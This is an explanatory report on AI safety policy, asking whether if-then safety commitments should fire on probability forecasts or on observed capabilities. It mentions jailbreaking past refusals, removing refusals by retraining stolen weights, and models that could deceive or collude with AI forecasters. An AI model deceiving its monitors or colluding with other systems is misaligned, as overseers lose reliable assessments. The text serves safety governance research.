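# Should AI safety commitments be triggered by forecasts rather than observed capabilities?

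## What is an if-then commitment, and how could a forecast trigger one?

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that specified safety measures must be in place if a specified condition holds. AI companies use such commitments to prepare for dangers that their models may not yet pose. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon until it has filters that reliably block such help.

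The condition in an if-then commitment is called the trigger. It is usually an observed trigger, meaning that a test or an event shows that a capability exists now. A forecast trigger would fire earlier, when the forecast probability of a future capability or harm passes a set level. This would give more lead time, which is the time between the trigger and the moment the safeguard is needed. Safeguards such as filters and security can take months or years to build, and a test that a finished model has just passed may leave almost no lead time. But a forecast trigger makes the commitment depend on a prediction, which may be wrong.

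Anthropic published the first company policy built on if-then commitments in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, reports that nine of the twelve policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must have stronger safeguards. The policies are voluntary and companies can rewrite them, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped some of its firmer promises.

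### Karnofsky's example: the weapons adviser

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it at length in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute. His main example is an AI model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. He notes that someone with the right expertise could make certain weapons of this kind on a modest budget, but few people have that expertise, and very few of those want to use it this way. The model would remove the protection that scarce expertise provides, because anyone with access to it would have an expert adviser.

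Karnofsky sets a threshold, which he calls a tripwire. A model crosses it if its interactive advice can give a malicious person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might be anything above 10%. That probability describes what the model can do today, so nobody has to predict a future event to apply the definition.

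Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may deploy it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it, and may store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Both safeguards are necessary because users can often "jailbreak" a model by finding wording that gets past its refusals, and anyone who holds the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training. A developer that can't manage both should neither deploy nor store such a model. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing development once there are warning signs that the threshold is near.

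Much of the appeal of if-then commitments is political, because people can sign the same text without agreeing on when a dangerous capability will arrive. Those who think it is imminent can expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades off can expect to pay for little more than some testing. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, make the same point when they describe evaluations under this approach as "tripwires rather than forecasts". A forecast trigger loses some of this appeal, since the two camps would have to agree on whose probability estimate to use.

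### How developers test for a threshold

The ideal test of the weapons adviser would give amateurs basic equipment and the model, tell them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes. The closest is a laboratory trial with a harmless organism that poses similar difficulties. Testers can also have a human expert play a future AI over a chat channel, see where the amateurs need most help, and turn the transcripts into automated questions. The cheapest method, and the most common when Karnofsky wrote, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry.

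The tests that take little effort to run are much easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but a good score is only weak evidence that it is one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest relevant tests that anyone could run in practice, such as having the model walk an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If a model passes one, Karnofsky argues, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has crossed the threshold.

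Developers also leave a safety margin between the capability level that triggers the commitment and the level they believe is dangerous. Anthropic's first policy aimed for a margin equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and required new tests at every fourfold increase. The margin only works if capability does not cross all of it between two rounds of tests, so an observed trigger with a margin already relies on a small forecast about the pace of progress.

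Biology shows how hard the testing is. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post for METR (2026). That summer researchers gave 153 novices eight weeks of laboratory tasks that together modelled the steps of building a virus. Some novices had AI help and the others had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the whole workflow. With groups of equal size, that is about four people against five, too few to detect any but a large effect. On computer-based tasks, however, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI help outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts.

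Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" about whether these models had crossed the threshold. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the same tests don't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are out before the results are in. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution. The observed trigger therefore depended on a judgement of how likely the danger was, which the policy did not require anyone to state as a number.

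Even so, there are reasons why observed triggers are the norm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare thresholds based on a model's capabilities with thresholds based on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. They consider the harm-based thresholds more principled, since harm is what people care about, but they think the estimates are still too unreliable to be given much weight, and recommend that companies rely mainly on capabilities. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also want triggers tied to observable indicators in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked. They argue that nobody has a track record of predicting the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people), because it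 has never happened.

### What a probability forecast is, and how to score one

Track records matter because a single outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may have been wrong, or this may have been the one time in five that such an event happens. Only a series of forecasts can distinguish the two. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster predicts, so that about 20% of the events given a 20% chance happen.

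Calibration is not sufficient. Suppose that one in five questions of some type turns out "yes". Someone who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has told nobody which events to worry about. The Brier score picks this up. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

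If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance and it happens, the score for that question is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the same forecaster gives a second event a 30% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09. The forecaster's overall score is the average, 0.065. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question gives 0.25. Because the errors are squared, confident mistakes are penalized heavily. A 95% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores about 0.90.

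A forecast can only work as a trigger if it can be resolved, meaning that people can decide whether the event happened using rules fixed in advance. "AI becomes dangerous by 2028" can't be resolved because it doesn't define "dangerous", so people will still disagree in 2029 about whether it happened.

Discussions in this field often refer to two sources of forecasts, superforecasters and prediction markets. Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. They are usually not AI specialists, while AI researchers usually have no forecasting record, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for deciding which kind of expertise should weigh more for long-range AI questions. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 20 cents, traders are putting the chance at about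 20%, though the price is not very informative when hardly anyone is trading.

### The six parts of a forecast trigger

A promise to act "if serious risk looks likely" is too vague to enforce. An enforceable forecast trigger must specify the event, the time horizon, the source of the forecast, the probability level, the required action, and the condition for lifting that action. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) wants forecasts to trigger regulatory oversight, with events defined as exactly as they are in prediction-market contracts.

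Here is an invented commitment for the weapons adviser, first with a forecast trigger and then with an observed one.

| Part | Forecast trigger | Observed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Event | In a controlled trial of the developer's best model with its refusals removed, at least 15% of novices complete a harmless stand-in for making a dangerous virus, and at least twice the share in an internet-only group | The same trial result |
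| Time horizon | Within 12 months of the forecast | None; the trial is over |
| Source | The median of 15 superforecasters, whom an outside institute selects and polls every month | The institute that ran the trial |
| Probability level | 20% or more, two months running | None; the result meets the mark or it doesn't |
| Action | Within 90 days, filters against weapons advice and security against theft of the weights; no stronger model goes out before both are working | The same |
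| Condition for lifting | The median stays below 10% for three months running | A repeat trial with the newest model falls short of the mark |

Suppose the median is 22% in January and 24% in February, so the safeguards are due by the end of May. If a trial meets the mark at the end of November, the safeguards will have been in place for six months. Under the observed trigger, the developer would only start the 90 days in November and finish in late February, with the tested model possibly in public use throughout.

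But if the trial falls short of the mark, the developer will have paid for safeguards, and perhaps held back a product, to guard against a capability that did not arrive within the year. Even with perfectly calibrated forecasters, this would happen four times in five if the trigger fired at exactly 20%. Whoever signs such a commitment has to accept in advance that most alarms will look false afterwards, and that this won't show the forecasters were bad.

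The gap in the table between the 20% trigger and the 10% threshold for lifting keeps the safeguards from switching on and off with small changes in the median. The forecasts can be resolved only if somebody runs the trial, so money must be set aside for one every year. Otherwise, nobody learns whether the panel was any good. A condition for lifting is useful with any trigger. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that all leading developers stop certain work whenever one of them discovers a sufficiently dangerous capability, uses an observed trigger and also specifies when work may resume.

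The event could instead be a harm, such as a mass-casualty attack in which the model played a substantial part. The forecast would then normally be conditional, giving the probability of such an attack within a year if the developer releases the model without extra filters. This is closer to what people fear, but it is harder to score, because if the developer adds the filters, the forecast can't be checked against what happens.

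### Three roles for a forecast

So far, this section has discussed forecasts that make a safeguard mandatory, which is the most demanding role a forecast could have. A forecast could also have a less demanding role, and the case for each role is different.

The weakest role for a forecast is to inform a decision without determining it. A board or regulator sees the forecast alongside the test results and decides as it likes. Koessler and colleagues would let risk estimates inform decisions in this way, as one consideration among several. The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate, because the people deciding will have some view of the future anyway, and a scored forecast only has to improve on their unscored guess.

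A forecast can also prompt preparation or more testing. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper suggests that a company that expects the threshold capability in a certain number of years can work backwards to when it must hire security staff and start building its filters. The version of OpenAI's policy that METR reviewed allows forecasts to bring a model under the policy's procedures while the model is still in development. A false alarm in these cases wastes some staff time and a testing budget, so even mediocre forecasts could be useful if they come early enough to act on.

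Using a forecast to compel a safeguard or a pause carries more risk. A false alarm may delay a valuable product or let a less careful rival take the lead, and a forecast that stays too low may give a company an excuse to wait. People also have a reason to push the forecast up or down when it can compel action. The forecasts therefore have to be accurate near the level that triggers the commitment, on the kind of question the commitment depends on, and they have to stay accurate under that pressure.

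One commitment can use the same forecast in all three ways. In the invented example, the institute might report the median to the developer's board every month, regardless of its value. A median of 5% might require the developer to book the laboratory and recruit the novices, and the safeguards would be required only at 20%.

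## What is gained and lost by acting before a capability is observed?

Acting on a forecast allows more time to prepare safeguards, but some of them will guard against dangers that never arrive. Disagreement over whether this trade-off is worthwhile comes partly from different beliefs about AI, but much of it depends on practical matters such as how long a safeguard takes to build and how much it costs.

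### Why a test result can come too late

The simplest argument for acting on a forecast is that safeguards are slow to build. Painter (2025) warned in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* that security work could become the bottleneck in developing more advanced models. One small company had told Painter, who directs policy at METR, that meeting the proposed security levels might mean halting research and moving its entire team of 30 people onto the problem. Laws take even longer. Transformer, an AI policy publication, pointed out in 2024 that legislators who wait for a model to cross a threshold before starting work might need another 24 months.

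Tests can also miss abilities. A model that fails a test may pass it with a different prompt, further training or better tools, and Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely. Ruling one out gets harder as models improve, because the developer needs related tasks that the model fails. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discusses a model that, by METR's central estimate, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. But the test had few tasks that the model couldn't do, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a commitment had set its threshold at 40 hours, nobody could have told whether the model had crossed it.

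Forecasts have this problem too, since many extend a trend in the same test results. But the trend may be more reliable than any single measurement. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times for the tasks. The estimated speed of progress changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift each model's measured level by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

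METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out that a company may use a model internally before anyone outside has tested it. During that time, thieves could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended. A test just before public release comes too late to prevent any of these. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than release, because a company can withdraw a model from the public, but somebody may steal the weights once they exist. It therefore wants developers to forecast a model's capabilities before training it, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards can't handle. Observed capabilities can't trigger a commitment at that stage because there is no model to test yet. The developer could test a smaller or half-trained model, but would still have to forecast what the finished one will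 do.

### The case for waiting

A test result is easier to agree on than a probability. Suppose 18% of the novices in the invented commitment complete the harmless stand-in for a virus. A company that dislikes the result can question the protocol or ask for a repeat, but it is disputing something that was observed. If a panel puts the chance of that result at 22%, the company can find other forecasters who put it at 12%, and it may have to act long before anyone learns who was closer. Companies also have to do little under observed triggers if the danger never comes, so sceptics can accept them.

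Both advantages of waiting for an observed capability are smaller in practice than they sound. Outsiders can't always check an observation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a high level of access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers can't fully check the reasoning behind them. An observed trigger also stops sparing developers from safeguards that may prove unnecessary once tests can no longer rule the danger out. Anthropic added precautionary safeguards in 2025 for this reason, and other major developers have done the same, according to a think-tank briefing, BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

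In politics, the case for waiting is usually made as a call for "evidence-based" policy. Such calls were prominent in the 2024 fight over SB 1047, a California bill that would have required AI companies to write and follow safety commitments. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and Governor Gavin Newsom appealed to "empirical evidence and science" when he vetoed the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new kind of regulation until people understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The objection most relevant to forecast triggers came from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash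 Kapoor, who hold that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence isn't meaningful because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that evidence of risk should meet a high standard before policymakers commit themselves heavily. Meanwhile, they ask for early-warning systems that would give society more time, and for a blueprint that pairs possible conditions, such as a specific capability, with policy responses. As Transformer noted, this is very close to an if-then commitment.

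Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a skewed sample. Researchers study what they can easily measure, companies disclose what suits them, and a clean record is weak evidence of safety when a system's failures are rare but severe. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions and exploded on the tenth. They also note that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used demands for more proof to delay regulation for decades.

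Their distinction between two kinds of rules is more useful for choosing a trigger. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do with a model, while process rules require things like registration, risk assessments and incident reports. They accept that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule, because process rules impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. On this view, the amount of evidence needed depends on how burdensome the rule is, which many people in the "evidence-based" camp could accept too.

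### A safety margin is already a forecast

Developers who leave a safety margin or set early-warning thresholds act before a model is plainly dangerous. But to choose the size of the margin, someone has to predict how fast capability will grow while the safeguards are being built.

If safeguards take T months to build and capability doubles every d months, then before they are ready capability grows by a factor of

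2^(T/d)

and the safety margin has to be at least that large. Suppose that the safeguards take nine months. METR's time horizon, the length of software task (in skilled human time) that a model completes half the time, has been growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the results. That works out at a doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace there are 2.5 doublings in nine months, and capability grows about 5.7-fold. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, and this gives growth of only about 2.4-fold. If models became dangerous at a time horizon of 40 hours, the trigger would have to be at about 7 hours under the faster pace and 16 hours under the slower one.

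If a company misjudges the pace of progress, its safeguards will be ready too late or too early. Suppose safeguards take nine months to build, and the company sets its margin by assuming that capability doubles every seven months. If capability actually doubles every 3.6 months, it crosses the whole margin in a little over four and a half months, and the company then has a dangerous model without adequate safeguards for more than four months. With the opposite mistake, the safeguards are ready eight and a half months before anyone needs them. The margin also has to account for the time between tests. If the company tests every three months, a model may cross the trigger just after a test, so the margin has to cover twelve months of growth, which is about tenfold at the faster pace.

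The pace of progress is also hard to estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. For a capability that used to double every seven months, the nine-month margin would be 3.2-fold at the low end of that range and 14.5-fold at the high end. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds that the recent speed-up may not extend to tasks where correctness is hard to verify, so the right margin for software could be wider than necessary for some other kinds of work.

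These multiples are also only a rough measure of ability. Fithian (2026) finds in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that a jump from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The measurement error that ErnestScribbler describes, a factor of 2.3, could use up nearly all of a 2.4-fold margin before capability grew at all.

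A commitment may not state the growth rate assumed in setting its margin. A company could at least publish that rate and recalculate the margin when the measured rate changes.

### How likely must a harm be before acting is worthwhile?

Weather forecasters have a standard way to choose the probability at which to act. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, explain it with Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers run to help him, they each lose an hour's work, worth $60 in total. If they stay home and there is a wolf, they lose three sheep worth $600. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 60/600, or 10%.

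In this story the villagers save all the sheep if they come. An AI safeguard may avert only part of the loss, so the rule needs one more term. Let p be the probability of the harm if nobody acts, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the expected loss that acting averts. The expected costs are:

- without action: p × L
- with action: C + p × (1 − e) × L

Acting is worthwhile if the second amount is smaller than the first. Subtracting p × (1 − e) × L from both leaves the cost-loss rule, which is to act when

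p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L)

If filters and better security cost $2 billion, the harm would cost $500 billion, and the safeguards would avert half of it, then the safeguards are worth their cost when the probability of harm is above 2 / (0.5 × 500), or 0.8%. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists ratios of cost to loss from studies of decisions that depend on the weather, including 2–5% for fruit growers and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. The AI example has a lower threshold because the possible loss is so large compared with the cost of the safeguards.

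The 0.8% here is a probability of harm, whereas the 20% in the invented commitment was a probability that a capability would arrive. The two are compatible. If an unprotected model with the capability had a 4% chance of leading to the harm, a 20% chance of the capability arriving would mean a 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.8% chance of harm.

### False alarms and political support

If forecasters are perfectly calibrated and raise an alarm when the chance of harm is exactly 0.8%, harm follows about once in 125 alarms when nobody acts, and once in 250 if safeguards halve the chance. Responding to ten such alarms would cost $20 billion, and there is a 92% chance that none of the ten would have led to harm even without safeguards. Over 125 alarms, the spending breaks even, because the safeguards cost $250 billion and prevent half of one expected $500 billion loss. But a legislature will see only a few alarms,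 each followed by a large bill and no disaster, so it will have little evidence of whether the forecasters are good or bad.

Roulston and Smith build this reaction into their model by assuming that people ignore more warnings as the share of false alarms rises. They then find the warning threshold with the lowest expected cost. In a simple version, where protection is very cheap compared with the loss, the best threshold is about 58%. The UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, which would be far too high if everyone obeyed every warning. In another version, protection costs 1% of the loss and false alarms only mildly discourage people. The best threshold is then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the expected cost by more than half.

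A company that would abandon a 0.8% trigger after a few false alarms might therefore do better with a higher one that it will keep. However, the saving in the model falls below 5% when people are very intolerant of false alarms and forecasters seldom give high probabilities, because forecasters then hardly ever issue a warning that people would heed. Forecasts of AI catastrophes may well follow this pattern. Forecasters could be right to give a catastrophe a 2% chance year after year, in which case a trigger set at 30% would never fire.

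Defining the trigger by the capability instead of the harm may help more. If the alarm sounds at a 20% chance of the capability, the capability arrives after one alarm in five, and people can see when it does. The danger and the safeguards are the same as with an alarm set at a 0.8% chance of harm, but people can check the forecasters' record much sooner.

### When the action is cheap or reversible

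False alarms matter less when each one costs little. The table applies the rule to three actions that guard against the same $500 billion loss. The actions' costs and effects are invented.

| Action | Cost (C) | Share of loss averted (e) | Threshold | How often harm follows an alarm at the threshold, if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra testing and planning | $20 million | 0.05 | 0.08% | 1 in 1,250 |
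| Filters and security | $2 billion | 0.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 125 |
| Long pause in development | $50 billion | 0.8 | 12.5% | 1 in 8 |

Testing, the cheapest action, has by far the most false alarms but is probably the easiest to defend. Hardly anyone outside the company would notice $20 million of unnecessary testing, while a single unnecessary pause costing $50 billion might end the policy. Casper and colleagues reach roughly the same conclusion about process rules by a different argument.

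Reversibility lowers C. If a company can lift a restriction as soon as the forecast falls, a false alarm restricts it for only the weeks or months in between. C is also lower for safeguards that the company will eventually need anyway. Building $2 billion of security a year early costs perhaps $100 million in lost returns, plus a year of running costs. If we count only the $100 million, the threshold falls from 0.8% to 0.04%. Karnofsky thinks it plausible that strong security for model weights would help against many risks, including some that nobody has thought of yet, so money spent on it too early is unlikely to be a complete waste. A delayed product launch is harder to reverse because the company may never win back the customers it loses.

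### Where the rule runs into trouble

People who agree on the probability may still disagree widely about the size of the loss, L. In the main example, the threshold is 8% if the loss is $50 billion and 0.08% if it is $5 trillion. Someone who expects an expensive accident at worst and someone who fears a global catastrophe could therefore accept the same forecast but set thresholds that differ by a factor of 100.

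Richardson stresses that a suitable threshold also depends on the particular user's costs and losses. An AI company pays the whole $2 billion for its safeguards, but might bear only $20 billion of the harm, through lawsuits and lost business. Its own threshold would be 2 / (0.5 × 20), or 20%, which is 25 times the threshold for society as a whole. Even with perfect forecasts, a company that considers only its own interests would set a voluntary trigger too high.

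The rule is also less suited to irreversible losses. Richardson notes that it assumes a decision-maker who cares only about average cost in the long run. That is reasonable for a road authority, which makes many gritting decisions every winter. But a society that can't recover from a catastrophe has no later decisions over which to average out the loss, which is a reason to act at a lower probability than the formula gives. There still has to be some limit, because if L is infinite, any probability above zero justifies any expense, and the trigger would always be on. Very low probability forecasts are also hard to check, because it would take at least hundreds of resolved questions to show that a forecaster can tell 0.8% from 0.08%.

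The rule also leaves out the option of waiting to learn, since it compares acting now only with not acting. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous and, if it is, a 20% chance that it causes the $500 billion harm within a year. The probability of harm is then 2%, well above the 0.8% threshold. Assume that the safeguards work as soon as the company pays for them. Acting now costs $2 billion and averts an expected $5 billion in harm, for a net gain of $3 billion. The company could instead run a cheap three-month trial that settles whether the model is dangerous, and pay for safeguards only if it is. This lowers the expected cost to $0.2 billion. The safeguards would cover only nine months of the year, so they would avert an expected $3.75 billion, for a net gain of $3.55 billion. Waiting is better here unless the trial takes longer than about four months.

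*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, favours this kind of learning as the default for new technologies, with regulators periodically reviewing and updating the rules. For extreme risks, it recommends that regulators first specify the outcome they fear and then plan for scenarios that could lead to it.

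How long a company can safely wait depends on how soon the danger will arrive, which also has to be forecast. Suppose safeguards take nine months to put in place and a trial takes three. If the danger is 18 months away, the company can finish the trial first and still have six months to spare. If the danger is nine months away, running the trial first leaves three months without protection. The company may also learn less from the trial than it hoped, because a stronger model may already be out by the time the results are in, as Anthropic found with its biology tests.

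## What forecast triggers have been proposed, and how would they work?

Few people have worked out a forecast trigger in detail. In the fullest proposal, by the economist Jason Abaluck, AI models would forecast disasters using AI companies' own information, and development would stop if the probability got too high. Other proposals would use forecasts to set a fee or only to inform people, and one would cap the speed of AI progress to reduce reliance on forecasting.

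### AI forecasters inside the companies

Abaluck doubts that capability tests are enough. A measured capability may be a poor proxy for danger, and a model may already be dangerous because of an ability nobody measured. The people best able to foresee such dangers work at AI companies, which would bear only part of the harm from a disaster. Abaluck therefore proposes giving the insiders' information to outside forecasters.

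A government agency or its contractor would build several forecasting systems, called evaluators, on top of leading AI models. Each would have read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. The evaluators would run in secure environments with no outbound network connection, so that one built on Anthropic's model, for example, could not pass OpenAI's secrets to Anthropic. The only outputs would be the evaluators' probability forecasts and sealed explanations for the regulator.

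Each evaluator would separately estimate the probability of specified disasters within 1, 3, 6 and 12 months, assuming the company keeps to its current plans. The events include a biological disaster and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. A dashboard would show how the probabilities change as new information comes in. Superforecasters would add less frequent predictions until the models match them. In June 2026, Abaluck still rated superforecasters above the best models. The systems under assessment might deceive the AI forecasters or collude with them, which is one reason to use several forecasters built on different models.

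The four horizons need different trigger levels. If the chance of a disaster is steady at 1% a month, it is about 3% over three months and 11% over a year, so a trigger at 5% would fire on the 12-month forecast but not on the three-month one. Koessler and colleagues point out that, in general, a shorter period needs a stricter limit.

Someone also has to combine the probabilities of different disasters into one headline number. Abaluck says the rule for doing this must be fixed in advance and suggests, as an example, taking the highest individual probability. This could understate the danger. If three unrelated disasters each have a 2% chance, the headline number is 2%, but the chance of at least one is nearly 6%. Koessler and colleagues report that American rocket launches once had separate limits for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, each at 30 in a million. Launches now have a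 single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which is probably a better model for AI.

The proposal has no rule for combining the evaluators' forecasts. If five evaluators put the probability of the same disaster at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 12%, a 5% trigger would fire if the rule used the highest forecast, but not if it used the median, which is 2%.

When the headline number passes the set level, Abaluck thinks the most natural response is to pause further frontier development, during which human auditors can examine the company's work. Development resumes once the probability of disaster, assuming development resumes, has stayed low for a fixed period. The rule needs this assumption because the pause itself may lower the actual chance of disaster, so a rule based on the actual chance could end the pause before anyone had fixed the problem.

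### The contract for a biological disaster

Abaluck uses an example about GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, to show how precisely each forecast must be worded, and specifies five things in advance.

| Part | Example | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | OpenAI gives outside developers general access to GPT-7 before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biosecurity safeguards | Whether the forecast still applies if OpenAI delays the model or protects it |
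| Outcome | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least 1 million people | Whether a smaller outbreak counts |
| Deadline | 1 June 2029 | How long to wait before scoring the forecast |
| Place | Anywhere in the world | Whether deaths abroad count |
| Causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially | Whether it is enough that the attackers happened to use GPT-7 |

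The missing safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous biology requests and checking the identity of customers who make high-risk requests. A high probability under this contract therefore mainly supports adding those safeguards. To justify a pause, the regulator would want a second forecast that assumes OpenAI releases GPT-7 with the safeguards. If the evaluators estimate the probability of the disaster at 1.4% without the safeguards and 0.2% with them, and the safeguards cause the difference, the regulator could require them and let development continue.

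Sarma and colleagues criticize simple forecasts because a decision-maker can learn little from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given action would change it. They would rather use forecasts to build scenarios to prepare for than to optimize around a single number. Abaluck largely concedes the point, accepting that the forecasts can show that some action is needed without showing which one.

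The deadline is also a problem. If OpenAI released GPT-7 in late May 2028, the contract would cover only about a year, but Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years. The contract could resolve as "no" while a plot that GPT-7 made possible was still under way.

### What the evaluators would have to prove first

Nobody can build up a track record on incidents that kill a million people. Abaluck therefore wants the evaluators to prove themselves on more frequent events before they have any power over companies:

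- With inside information, they should beat public forecasts of things like the release dates of flagship models, the benchmark scores of unreleased models, and company valuations after a release.
- They should correctly forecast events that are closer to a catastrophe. Examples are biosecurity failures short of a disaster, AI performance on laboratory troubleshooting, and AI success at persuading people to do something costly in the physical world.
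- On both kinds of question, they should beat superforecasters or prediction markets.

One suggested test concerns recursive self-improvement. Anthropic asked its model Claude Mythos Preview to speed up code that trains a small neural network. The model achieved roughly a 52-fold speedup, compared with fourfold for a skilled human. Abaluck proposes repeating this with larger networks, such as earlier Claude models, and checking whether the evaluators can forecast the speedups.

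Passing these tests would show that the evaluators can make good use of inside information. But an evaluator could predict benchmark scores very well and still have little idea how many people want to release a virus, because company code and research notes don't contain that. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence about malicious groups. An evaluator for biological disasters would probably need both kinds of knowledge.

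### How high should the threshold be?

Abaluck does not set a threshold. The proposal's only figure is for an extreme case, in which a chance above 10% of human extinction within a year would require immediate action. Abaluck also accepts that much smaller extinction risks could justify a shutdown.

Treaty proposals have the same gap. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory says countries should pause AI when government AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. In a discussion under *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, it acknowledges that others will have to settle when to pause. Its paper *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews a plan by Cass-Beggs and others with two levels of risk. Above a "tolerable" level, only a joint international laboratory could develop models, and above an "unacceptable" level, nobody could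 until adequate safety mechanisms existed. The plan describes both levels only in words, so two institutes with the same forecast could still disagree about whether a model had passed them.

Regulators in other industries do set numerical risk limits, and most seem to have copied them from one another, according to Koessler and colleagues. Applying these limits to AI gives strange results. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the death toll, so the maximum yearly probability is one in 100,000 for an accident that kills 10 people and one in a billion for one that kills 1,000. For a million deaths, the formula gives a limit of one in a quadrillion. No forecaster could distinguish that from one in a million, so the trigger would always be on.

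The cost-loss rule gives a more usable number. Suppose, as before, that a long pause costs $50 billion and averts 80% of the expected loss, and that the regulator values each life at $10 million. A million deaths then count as a $10 trillion loss, and the pause is worthwhile if their probability is above about 0.6%. But if the evaluators report 1% when the true figure is 0.1%, the regulator spends $50 billion to avert an expected loss of $8 billion. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the concern that regulators could dramatically overestimate a catastrophe and delay or prohibit AI as a result.

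Experts are unsure whether crossing such a threshold should decide anything by itself. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts in autumn 2024 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model (1.22) and that a model that exceeds one should be examined further (1.49), but they were neutral on applying the threshold as a strict rule (0.00). They agreed only weakly with every way of choosing the number: expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

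Koessler and colleagues suggest using the probabilities less directly, to help set capability thresholds. A regulator would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and estimate how capable a model would have to be for the risk to exceed that level. Developers would then test for that degree of capability, so the trigger would still be an observed capability. A bad estimate would put the threshold in the wrong place, but people would have a chance to correct it before any model reached it.

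### Charging for risk

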